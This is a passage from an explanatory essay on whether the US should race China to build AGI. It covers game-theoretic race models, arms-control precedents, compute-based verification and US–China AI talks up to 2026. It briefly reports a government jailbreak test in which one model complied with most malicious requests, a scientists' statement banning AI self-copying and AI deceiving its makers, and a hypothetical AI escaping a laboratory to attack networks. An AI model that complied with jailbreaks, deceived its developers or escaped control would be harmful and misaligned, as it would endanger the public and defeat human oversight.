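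American models also did better in direct tests. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers worked for a rival government, and they were measuring protection against misuse, not alignment. Still, a developer that does little to prevent misuse may also do little to prevent an AI system from misbehaving on its own.

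## Whether getting there first was worth the risk

According to the fifth premise of the China objection, a Chinese victory would be worse than a hurried Western one. A hurried American developer might build an AGI that kills everybody, just as a careless Chinese developer might. The premise matters most if people can control AGI, so that a Chinese one does exactly what the Chinese Communist Party tells it.

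### The fear of a permanent dictatorship

In December 2022, readers of Grace's essay on slowing AI discussed why influential people at AI companies were so keen to race. Carl Shulman, who had written a mathematical model of AI races with Bostrom nine years earlier, replied that there were credible arguments for racing, especially for people who thought AI was unlikely to overpower humanity. He described one view that AI turning against humanity is a smaller risk than "a nasty eternal CCP dictatorship" would be if only the democracies gave up AI. He named Eric Schmidt as someone who made this argument publicly.

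Shulman was describing this view without saying that he held it. In a separate forum comment, he gave his own view that lock-in was not a remote possibility if the Communist Party led the way to AGI.

The argument depends on the dictatorship being eternal. Past dictators grew old and died, and they needed soldiers, police and officials who could desert them. An obedient AGI could watch everyone at once, command machines that never refuse an order, and keep enforcing a leader's wishes after the leader died. If China were far enough ahead, no foreign power could intervene. Someone who cares about the distant future could reasonably think this almost as bad as extinction.

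People who held this view could also argue that an American victory would reduce the risk of an accident as well as the risk of dictatorship. Shulman noted that AI safety had caught on even less in China than in liberal democracies, and that these people distrusted the Party's decisions and its honesty.

How much risk the West should accept to win depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose the other premises hold, so the West must either hurry and win or slow down and lose. Suppose also that a future with a working Western AGI has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a later Chinese AGI would have a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. The West should then hurry only if the extinction risk from hurrying is below the figure in the table.

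| Value of a Chinese-led future | Highest risk worth taking to win |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 100% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agreed about the danger of AI could disagree completely about racing. Most of the difference comes from whether they expected lock-in. A dictatorship that lasts fifty years is terrible for the people living under it but takes little away from a future of many thousands of years. A longtermist who does not expect lock-in should therefore choose a value near the top of the table.

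The fifth premise is also weak if nobody can control AGI, because then neither government wins. It is most convincing if alignment is easy, but most members of the AI safety community who made the objection had joined it because they thought alignment was hard.

### Chinese and Western control

Grace doubted that the winner's nationality would matter much even if alignment worked. She suggested to her friends that any humans aided by vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating "a glorious human-ish utopia." In her view, Chinese and American leaders have a lot in common as human beings, and a superintelligent adviser could help either see their mistakes.

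Her friends answered that the other side might never take the advice, because it might lock in whatever values it held at the time. They added that even if every project would be that foolish, their own side might start with better values and was more likely to use ideas from safety research. At its most extreme, their argument was that racing was still worthwhile even if it would probably kill everyone and any survivors would probably waste most of what the future could have been, because so much depended on who was in charge in the few good cases.

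A low chance of survival is no reason to stop caring who wins, but racing can also reduce that chance. Suppose an American-led future is worth 1 and a Chinese-led one is worth 0.5, and racing raises America's chance of winning from 20 to 70 percent. The average value of surviving then rises from 0.6 to 0.85. Racing is still not worth the risk if it cuts the chance of survival by more than about 30 percent, for example from 10 percent to less than 7 percent.

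The value of a Chinese-led future is hard to judge. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if the Party had superintelligence and nobody could overthrow it, it might relax its control and forbid little besides violent rebellion. The essay presents this as far from certain, because authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when they were secure, and free speech may be worth little if it cannot change anything. It also warns of economic stagnation, since centrally planned economies have not innovated as fast as liberal democracies.

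The Chinese Communist Party persecuted the Uighurs in Xinjiang even though they were no serious threat to its hold on China. That is a reason to doubt that a more secure Party would be more tolerant.

A fair comparison also depends on who would control an American AGI. Control would go to a particular president or company head, who might also want to keep it, although people who make the objection tend to picture "democracy" winning. American elections and courts make it harder for one person to hold on to power, and China has nothing equivalent. But those institutions work partly because an American president needs many people to cooperate, and an AGI could do those people's jobs.

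Good intentions would not guarantee a good outcome either. Shulman has written that most versions of utilitarianism, a moral theory that has strongly influenced effective altruism, would ruin nearly everyone now alive if someone applied them with unlimited power. The classical version, for instance, might divert the resources that all living things as we know them need to survive.

An American victory still looks safer than a Chinese one for anyone who values political freedom, because American institutions would have at least some chance of surviving it. But the fifth premise requires the difference to be large enough to outweigh the extra danger of hurrying, and nobody in the debate had a good way to measure that difference.

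### Grace's games

Grace used three simple games to test whether such a difference would justify a race. In each, two players decide separately whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other.

This is a classic arms race if building is otherwise harmless. If the rival abstains, a player gets 9 by building and 0 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the player loses 1 by building and 10 by abstaining. Each player therefore builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up with −1, when they would have had 0 if both had abstained.

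Grace called the next game the suicide race. If anyone builds, both players lose 10, and each builder loses 1 more. A player has no reason to build even if the rival is about to, because building would add to the player's loss without preventing any of it.

In the last game, building might destroy everything, but it isn't certain to. The table shows the average payoffs if the chance of disaster is 50 percent, with your payoff first.

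| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **You abstain** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

The best choice here is to do whatever the rival does. If both abstain, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both build.

Grace noted that a low enough chance of disaster would turn this into the arms race and a high enough one into the suicide race. She did not give the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 if both players abstain. If the rival builds, the payoff is −1 − 10*p* for building and −10 for abstaining. A player should therefore always build if *p* is below 0.45, copy the rival if *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never build if *p* is above 0.9.

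When a player does best by copying its rival, it has to guess what the rival will do. At *p* = 0.5, building is the better choice if the rival is more than 20 percent likely to build. At *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 50 percent. A mistaken belief that China was racing could therefore have been enough to make racing look sensible.

The game at first seems to weaken Grace's side of the argument. The median researcher in her survey put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and if *p* is in that range, the game is an ordinary arms race.

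But this result depends on numbers that Grace made up for illustration, and in her games losing to a rival has a payoff of −10, the same as extinction. If the payoff for extinction is −100 instead, building alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.08. A player should still copy a rival until *p* reaches 0.9, because in these games the world is no more likely to end if two players build than if one does.

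That last assumption is doubtful, since a second hurried project adds another chance of disaster. If each builder has an independent chance of causing one, then with Grace's original payoffs, copying a rival stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches about 0.68. If extinction also counts as a loss of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and the median researcher's estimate is close to the point where a player should refuse to build regardless of what the rival does.

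Other changes favor racing. One reply to Grace's essay said that policymakers and AI researchers expected far more benefit from AI than her payoffs allowed. If building added 1 unit to a player's payoff instead of subtracting 1, a player in her original game should copy a rival however high *p* was. So the games don't settle whether to race, though they show that having a rival is not a sufficient reason to do so.

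### When the rival is already racing

Grace also made a spreadsheet of more complicated models. In the first of them, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and more work on capabilities makes it more likely to build AGI first. She chose numbers that seem to favor racing:

- An unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre.
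- If there is such a lock-in, the rival has a 5 percent chance of choosing something actively terrible, and you have none.
- You would always make the best of an aligned AGI, while the rival has a 5 percent chance of wasting it.
- The rival puts everything into capabilities. You have a 50 percent chance of winning if you do the same and no chance if you put everything into safety.
- Half of your safety work also makes the rival's AGI safer.

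Even here, the best strategy is to put everything into safety. As a rough calculation, suppose every outcome that is mediocre or worse counts as a total loss. If both players race, neither has done any safety work, so the chance of failure is 14 percent whoever wins. If you put everything into safety, the rival certainly wins, but its AGI has an even chance of being aligned. The danger from an unaligned AGI falls by half to 7 percent, and the chance that the rival wastes an aligned one adds 2.5 percent, for a total of 9.5 percent.

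The result depends on the assumption that half of your safety work helps the rival. If none of it did, abandoning the race would leave the chance of failure at 14 percent, and you would do better to divide your effort between racing and safety. The assumption of one half may have been too generous for China in 2022. Chinese researchers could read Western safety papers, and some did, but the leading Chinese developers had hardly anyone whose job was to apply them.

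The result also depends on the 5 percent chance that the rival would waste an aligned AGI. By the same rough calculation, racing at full speed is better than putting everything into safety if that chance is above 14 percent. Someone who expected a Communist Party victory to end in permanent dictatorship would have put the chance much higher, so Grace's example does not refute the fifth premise. It does show that someone who thinks the rival is only slightly worse should not race, even if the rival is already racing.

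### *Racing to the Precipice*

The community had a formal model of AI races long before Grace wrote. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every level equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

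A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. With *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), so teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more.

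Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ is 1, which means a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
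|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

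Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over second place divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

The model supports the China objection in one respect, because a Western slowdown that shrank the American lead would leave the winner less room for safety. But if enmity fell by half, the leader could take twice as many precautions with the same lead. Saying that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction amounts to setting enmity (*e*) at 1. In the model, believing the fifth premise makes the race more dangerous, whether or not the premise is true.

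### Models from 2022

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody can wait until AI is safer. Researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI, including Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, added the option to wait in several papers in 2022. In one of these, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without danger.

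Greater enmity never makes this race safer, but a smaller gap between the two states can make it safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a decent chance of winning with poorer technology, it gambles. As it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate, or its technology is too poor to win, the trailing state prefers to wait, and the danger rises as it catches up.

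China was about two years behind in language models in 2022, when it looked more like a state that would wait, but since 2025 it has been months behind and looks more like one that would gamble. The comparison is loose, because Stafford and colleagues were thinking mainly of military and political uses of AI. But it gives some support both to the fear that a Western slowdown would narrow the gap and to the fear of making China feel desperate. Stafford and colleagues warned against using their results to argue for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers, since reducing enmity might work better.

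They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states use the most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, and hold back if the chance is above about 20 percent. If researchers cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent, both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding, and the total risk would rise.

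Trager, Dafoe and three others studied this problem, known as risk compensation, in a separate model that August. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that competitors may use a safety breakthrough to build something more powerful, which can cancel the benefit. It adds that an increase in total risk is highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. Safety research helps most when developers are already going as fast as they can, because they cannot respond to the extra safety by speeding up. That fits Grace's example, in which the rival was already putting everything into capabilities.

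Other work qualified the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023; working paper June 2022) that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Emery-Xu's summary adds that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in very decisive races. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may discover that one is far ahead, and so compete less. Good information about Chinese AI, such as Ding's, was therefore probably worth having, unless a lead of a few weeks would decide the race.

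### What the models leave out

Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. both assume that losing to a rival is no worse than a disaster. Armstrong et al. mention that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they leave that case out. Neither model therefore covers the people who thought an eternal dictatorship could be worse than extinction and who would take almost any risk to prevent it.

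In most of these models, the rivals are also equally careful and a win by any of them would be equally bad, while the China objection is about the differences between them. Grace's spreadsheet lets the players differ, which is one reason its results are harder to summarize.

Grace's three games reduce a long series of decisions to one. A reader of her essay pointed out that developers usually decide whether to build an AI slightly better than the current best. Most of the time this goes well and makes money, and nobody knows which step will be fatal. A developer who would never press a button with a 50 percent chance of killing everybody might still take a hundred small steps toward it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

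Each player in the models is also a whole team or country. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it may matter a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and money. They have a reason to race even if their country does not. She compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, thinking that another person might sprint too and would be clumsier.

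In the same article she listed facts that would decide whether hurrying made sense, including how much a slower pace would improve safety and how much worse it is to come second. Unlike the players in her simple games, people could also talk and make agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one such bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

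### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), Gwern asked people who wanted to race what they planned to do if they won. Gwern imagined America building AGI a year before China and considered several ways it could use that year. America could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with China in return for its cooperation. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth before the Chinese AGIs arrived.

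Gwern doubted that an American government would choose the drastic options, and thought winning would achieve little without them. The United States was in this position after 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking Moscow before the Soviet Union could build its own. Gwern said this plan could have preserved the American monopoly, whatever its other problems, but was never going to happen. Gwern also dismissed asking the AGIs for a solution, because they could only suggest plans that people had already refused to carry out.

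An advocate of racing could reply that AGI might improve itself fast enough to make a year's lead permanent. But as Alexander had argued, its makers would then have no chance to debug it.

Gwern's question also applies to China. If America could do nothing decisive with a year's lead, China probably couldn't either, and a Chinese victory would not lock anything in. The fifth premise would then be much weaker. To defend it, an objector would have to argue that Beijing would be more willing than Washington to attack its rivals while ahead. That is possible, but it is a further claim about China, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would discourage both governments.

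In an April 2026 post on World Spirit Sock Puppet, Grace compared the competition to several cities each racing to haul a huge wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace argued that other cities' hauling horses is no reason to want the biggest one in your own town square.

The image works well against people who think the existence of a race settles the matter. It works less well against Shulman's version of the argument, because someone who fears a Communist Party dictatorship thinks there is a good chance that the soldiers will obey whoever brings them in. That person has reason to worry about the horse in the next city as well as the one at home.

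Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) made a more careful case for staying ahead. The company expects AI to become powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale, and considers it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of governments like China's. In its good scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened export controls, disrupted Chinese distillation of American models and helped democracies adopt AI faster, and democracies then set the rules for AI. In its bad scenario, the United States has left loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up.

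This partly answers Gwern, since the winner would use its lead to set rules and negotiate. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed in its good scenario. Two of Anthropic's three measures would hold China back without requiring American laboratories to train more powerful models sooner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead of this kind lets the leader take more precautions.

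But the measures might also increase enmity, and Stafford and colleagues expect a hostile laggard with capable technology to gamble. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the policies it recommends would hinder its Chinese competitors. And the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate.

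## Whether an agreement with China was possible

The last premise of the China objection is that no agreement with China could remove the problem. In his August 2022 essay, Alexander wrote that the laws of physics did not rule out an agreement like those on arms control or climate change, but that it sounded really hard. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

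His friends had compared a deal with what the community was already attempting, which was also a long shot. Suppose researchers had a 30 percent chance of solving alignment in time, and a treaty that gave them ten more years would double it. Even a one-in-ten chance of getting that treaty would raise humanity's chances by 3 percentage points. Few technical projects in 2022 could have been expected to help as much, and hardly anyone was working on a treaty.

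Grace made the same complaint four months later. She wrote that in alignment "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts," whereas people took an obstacle to coordination as a reason to stop.

Alexander did not concede that a deal was likely, and the appeal of a treaty does not make it safer to slow down without one. A treaty can also do harm if China signs it and cheats, because the West would then have slowed down alone without knowing it. But the West would lose little if it offered a mutual slowdown with inspections and China refused.

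### Who "we" are

People who make the objection usually ask what happens if "we" slow down. Grace noticed that "we" could mean the United States, the AI safety community, or the speaker and a few readers, and that the speaker seldom had a good reason for choosing one. She added that if these groups have no good options, somebody else might. Her example was China, which could propose the mutual slowdown that Americans said they would accept.

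China's leaders would have made that proposal in 2022 only if they thought that AGI was coming and that it threatened them. Grace thought any rational government should worry about losing power to machines whose goals it cannot check. This argument ought to appeal to the Chinese Communist Party, which tolerates no rivals. But the clearest sign of such worry in a national plan was still the phrase "robot alienation," whose meaning was unclear.

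Chinese leaders would also have had to want a freeze while China was behind, and they had recently turned down a similar proposal. In 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. China declined, and one of its diplomats said it would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. A proposal to stop training larger models, made just after the October 2022 chip controls, would have looked like another way to keep China behind the United States.

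The Americans would have had to believe that China would keep its word. They would also have had to mean it when they said China was the obstacle, and most of them probably didn't. American companies wanted the profits from AI, and most of the reasons Grace had collected for not slowing down had nothing to do with China. Her argument works against people who sincerely say they would slow down if China did, but it is a poor prediction of what the US government would have done.

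Some people could have carried a message to the Chinese government. Fu Ying, a former ambassador, led the Chinese side of a dialogue on AI and national security that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution began in 2019. Gao Wen had lectured to Xi and later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI. Brian Tse knew people in both countries' AI communities. A safety researcher in Oxford or Berkeley was probably only a few introductions away from someone who had briefed Xi. But none of these people could speak for the American government, so they had no American offer to pass on.

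Grace also thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone has a reason to break. She pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because nobody wants to eat it. If building AGI were as obviously bad for the builder, spreading good information might be enough to prevent it. Countries have also held back from some technologies without a treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, and when a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the government imprisoned him.

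That case is encouraging about China but less so about AI, because edited babies would take decades to give a country any advantage, while a better AI model can make money within months. Builders would treat AGI like sand only if they were nearly certain that it would kill them, and few were.

### Proposals before ChatGPT

Much of the early work aimed to make cooperation easier, and none of it would have bound a government. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied companies that would all prefer to be careful but fear that their competitors won't be. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains from caution and the losses from recklessness, and have little to lose if others cheat and little to gain by cheating themselves. They recommended joint safety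 research, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting standards. A company that followed this advice would have promised to be open about its work and meet a minimum standard of care, but not to stop developing AI.

Judged by these conditions, a US–China agreement looks hard to reach. The two governments did not trust each other, and each thought it would lose a great deal if the other cheated. The only condition that favored cooperation was that both would suffer in a disaster, and officials in both countries would first have had to believe that one could happen.

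In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three colleagues addressed mistrust directly. They argued that Western and East Asian researchers often mistook misunderstandings for deep disagreements about values. They also thought that people who disagree about principles can still agree on practical matters, and that countries need common rules for only some uses of AI. They recommended translating key documents, holding major conferences on different continents and exchanging students. Tse was already doing much of this through translations and talks, and later continued through Concordia AI.

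This work was not binding, but it was useful because negotiators need counterparts who understand them. It was also slow, and it could not solve the problem if the two governments understood each other well and both still wanted to be first in AI.

Belfield's September 2022 proposal was much more ambitious. He imagined a state with strong evidence that a rival would be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could accept this, threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, or reach an agreement before the rival deployed anything. He considered an agreement the least bad choice, because he doubted that a great power would accept the rival's deployment and thought threats might start a war.

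Belfield's agreement had two main clauses. Neither side would deploy an advanced system until somebody had proved it was aligned, and the two sides would agree in advance on what it would be used for. Deployment included starting a training run likely to produce such a system, so the agreement could have halted development as well as use. Belfield thought it would be easy to agree on medicine and clean energy. Research in fundamental physics would be harder because it might lead to new weapons, and even deflecting asteroids has military uses.

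The second clause addresses a concern that most discussion of a slowdown left out. Someone who fears a permanent Communist Party dictatorship will not be reassured by a Chinese AGI that is provably aligned with the Party. But the clause makes the treaty much harder to negotiate, because the two governments would have to agree on the future of the world as well as on safety tests. Nobody could prove alignment in 2022, so the first clause amounted to an indefinite halt.

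### Why a deal looked hopeless

Nobody had agreed on what a treaty would limit. AGI has no settled definition, and the number of parameters, newspapers' favorite measure, had already made Wu Dao 2.0 look far more advanced than it was. Governments would also have wanted to keep AI for factories, hospitals and weapons while giving up dangerous AI, without knowing how to distinguish the two.

Software is also much harder to inspect than missiles. The parameters of GLM-130B, for example, take up about 260 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive, so an inspector who finds no dangerous model in a data center still knows little about whether one is stored elsewhere.

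In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating but not so much that it exposes a country's weaknesses to its enemy, and that often no level of inspection meets both conditions. An American inspector in a Chinese AI laboratory could hardly avoid learning how good its models were, and a Chinese inspector at OpenAI might learn how to copy OpenAI's models.

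Relations were also getting worse. On August 5, 2022, three days before Alexander published his essay, China cut off several lines of contact with the United States, including climate talks and talks between military commanders, because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Proposing an AI treaty that week would have sounded absurd, but in November Xi and Biden met in Bali and agreed to resume the climate talks. Grace listed sudden changes like this among the reasons for buying time, since every extra year is another chance for relations to improve.

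The nuclear precedent is mixed. Belfield wrote that early plans for international control of atomic weapons failed because the United States was not very interested and Stalin was paranoid. The books that founded modern arms control came out in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first bilateral agreement on nuclear arms eleven years later, in 1972. If AGI was due around 2040, as in Alexander's example, there was time for a process of that length. People who expected AGI in the 2020s had much more reason to doubt that an agreement could come in time.

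China's own record is also mixed. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it was willing to give up chemical weapons and accept intrusive inspections of its chemical plants, but it has never let foreigners limit or count its nuclear weapons.

A binding treaty in 2022 was very unlikely, mainly because neither government took AGI seriously enough to give up anything for it. But the sixth premise is the much stronger claim that no deal could come in time, which nobody in the debate had shown.

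### Counting chips

Software is hard to inspect, and the best alternative is to inspect hardware. Training a very capable model takes thousands of advanced chips, which have to be made, shipped, housed and powered. In 2022, nearly all of these chips depended on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. A treaty could therefore set a numerical limit on the compute used in a single training run, without defining AGI.

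Belfield suggested tracking how many chips a country had, made, and imported, and how large data centers were using them. Inspectors could visit sites, satellites could detect heat, and states could warn each other before big training runs. He also imagined locks that would let a run begin only if both countries gave permission, modeled on the devices that stop one person from arming a nuclear weapon. He proposed protecting whistleblowers too, because defectors had helped expose the Soviet germ weapons program.

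Checking compliance was less practical in 2022 than it sounds, because training runs were still small enough to hide. GLM-130B's developers used 768 GPUs, which probably drew well under a megawatt, about as much as a large office building, so satellites would not have detected the run. A run a thousand times as large, on the same chips and over the same two months, would need 768,000 GPUs and about 600 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Newer chips would reduce both numbers, but such a site would still be hard to hide. Checking therefore gets easier as training runs get bigger, provided the treaty allows runs small enough to conceal.

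Even so, an inspector at a large data center needs to know what the chips have been doing. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and a large group of coauthors, recommended better measurement of compute and new security features for AI chips. In March 2023, just too late for the debate, the Harvard computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published the first detailed design for checking a training limit. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after the DeepMind model, proposed that each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records.

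Random sampling works well if inspectors know where all the chips are. Suppose a government secretly uses 1 percent of its AI chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check one chip at random have a 99 percent chance of missing the run, but if they check 300, that chance falls to about 5 percent (0.99^300). Sampling cannot detect the use of chips that are missing from the inspectors' list, and American export controls make that problem worse, because a company that has smuggled in thousands of GPUs will not want to declare them.

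In 2022 the idea was promising but undeveloped. Belfield himself said it was unclear whether the two sides could reassure each other enough. The timing was good in one respect, because China could make hardly any advanced chips, so foreign sales records would have given a fairly complete list of the ones it owned. That list gets harder to compile as China builds its own chip industry.

### Talks since 2023

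Scientists reached agreement first. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and leading Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement listing "red lines" for AI. They include bans on AI copying or improving itself without human approval and on AI deceiving its makers. The signers wanted governments to require developers to register models above certain limits. The meeting showed that some Chinese experts were willing to discuss loss of control with Western ones, but scientists can't commit their governments.

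The governments have gone more slowly, as the table shows.

| Date | Place | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | With 26 other countries, that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing; these were their first official talks devoted to AI |
| November 2024 | Lima | People, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
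| May 2026 | Beijing | To start a new round of talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | Washington | To hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the May summit's new channels would achieve. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials were more enthusiastic and thought safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If so, talks would be worth having even if they never produced a treaty, because they would help each side find out whether it was in a race.

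In September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the new Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the safety community's sense. In The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the dialogue's purpose as preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, a description that leaves out accidents.

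The incident channel could matter more. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American networks, a quick warning might keep Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

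Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Askell and her coauthors had recommended something similar for companies. Bessent's plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump has openly opposed stronger measures. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that in September he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 19, Euronews contrasted the two leaders in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

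China has called for cooperation and an American president has turned down global regulation, which is awkward for the China objection because it assumes that China would be the one to refuse. It is also awkward for Grace's argument, since a president who turns down global regulation might also turn down a Chinese offer to slow down. But Xi has not made that offer. Calling for cooperation is easy for a country that is behind, and it might become harder if the Americans asked to inspect China's data centers.

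The agreement on military AI is the closest the two countries have come to a limit on AI. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. Neither version restricts how powerful an AI system either country may build. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents in other countries.

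Belfield wrote in October 2022 that AI did not yet have an equivalent of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, let alone of the arms limitation talks that followed. The incident channel is a plausible equivalent of the hotline. The first limits on nuclear arms came nine years after the hotline, and AI is developing much faster than missiles did.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

People who now want a verified halt are asking for far more than the United States and China have discussed. The most detailed draft comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the two countries, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of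 Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

The low limits address the worry about small, hidden training runs, but they would also bar companies from training anything like the models that more than a billion people now use. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were allowed. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to tell whether a few mathematicians in Hangzhou or San Francisco have found a better algorithm. Interviews and whistleblowers would help, though probably more in America than in China, where exposing a state secret is far more dangerous.

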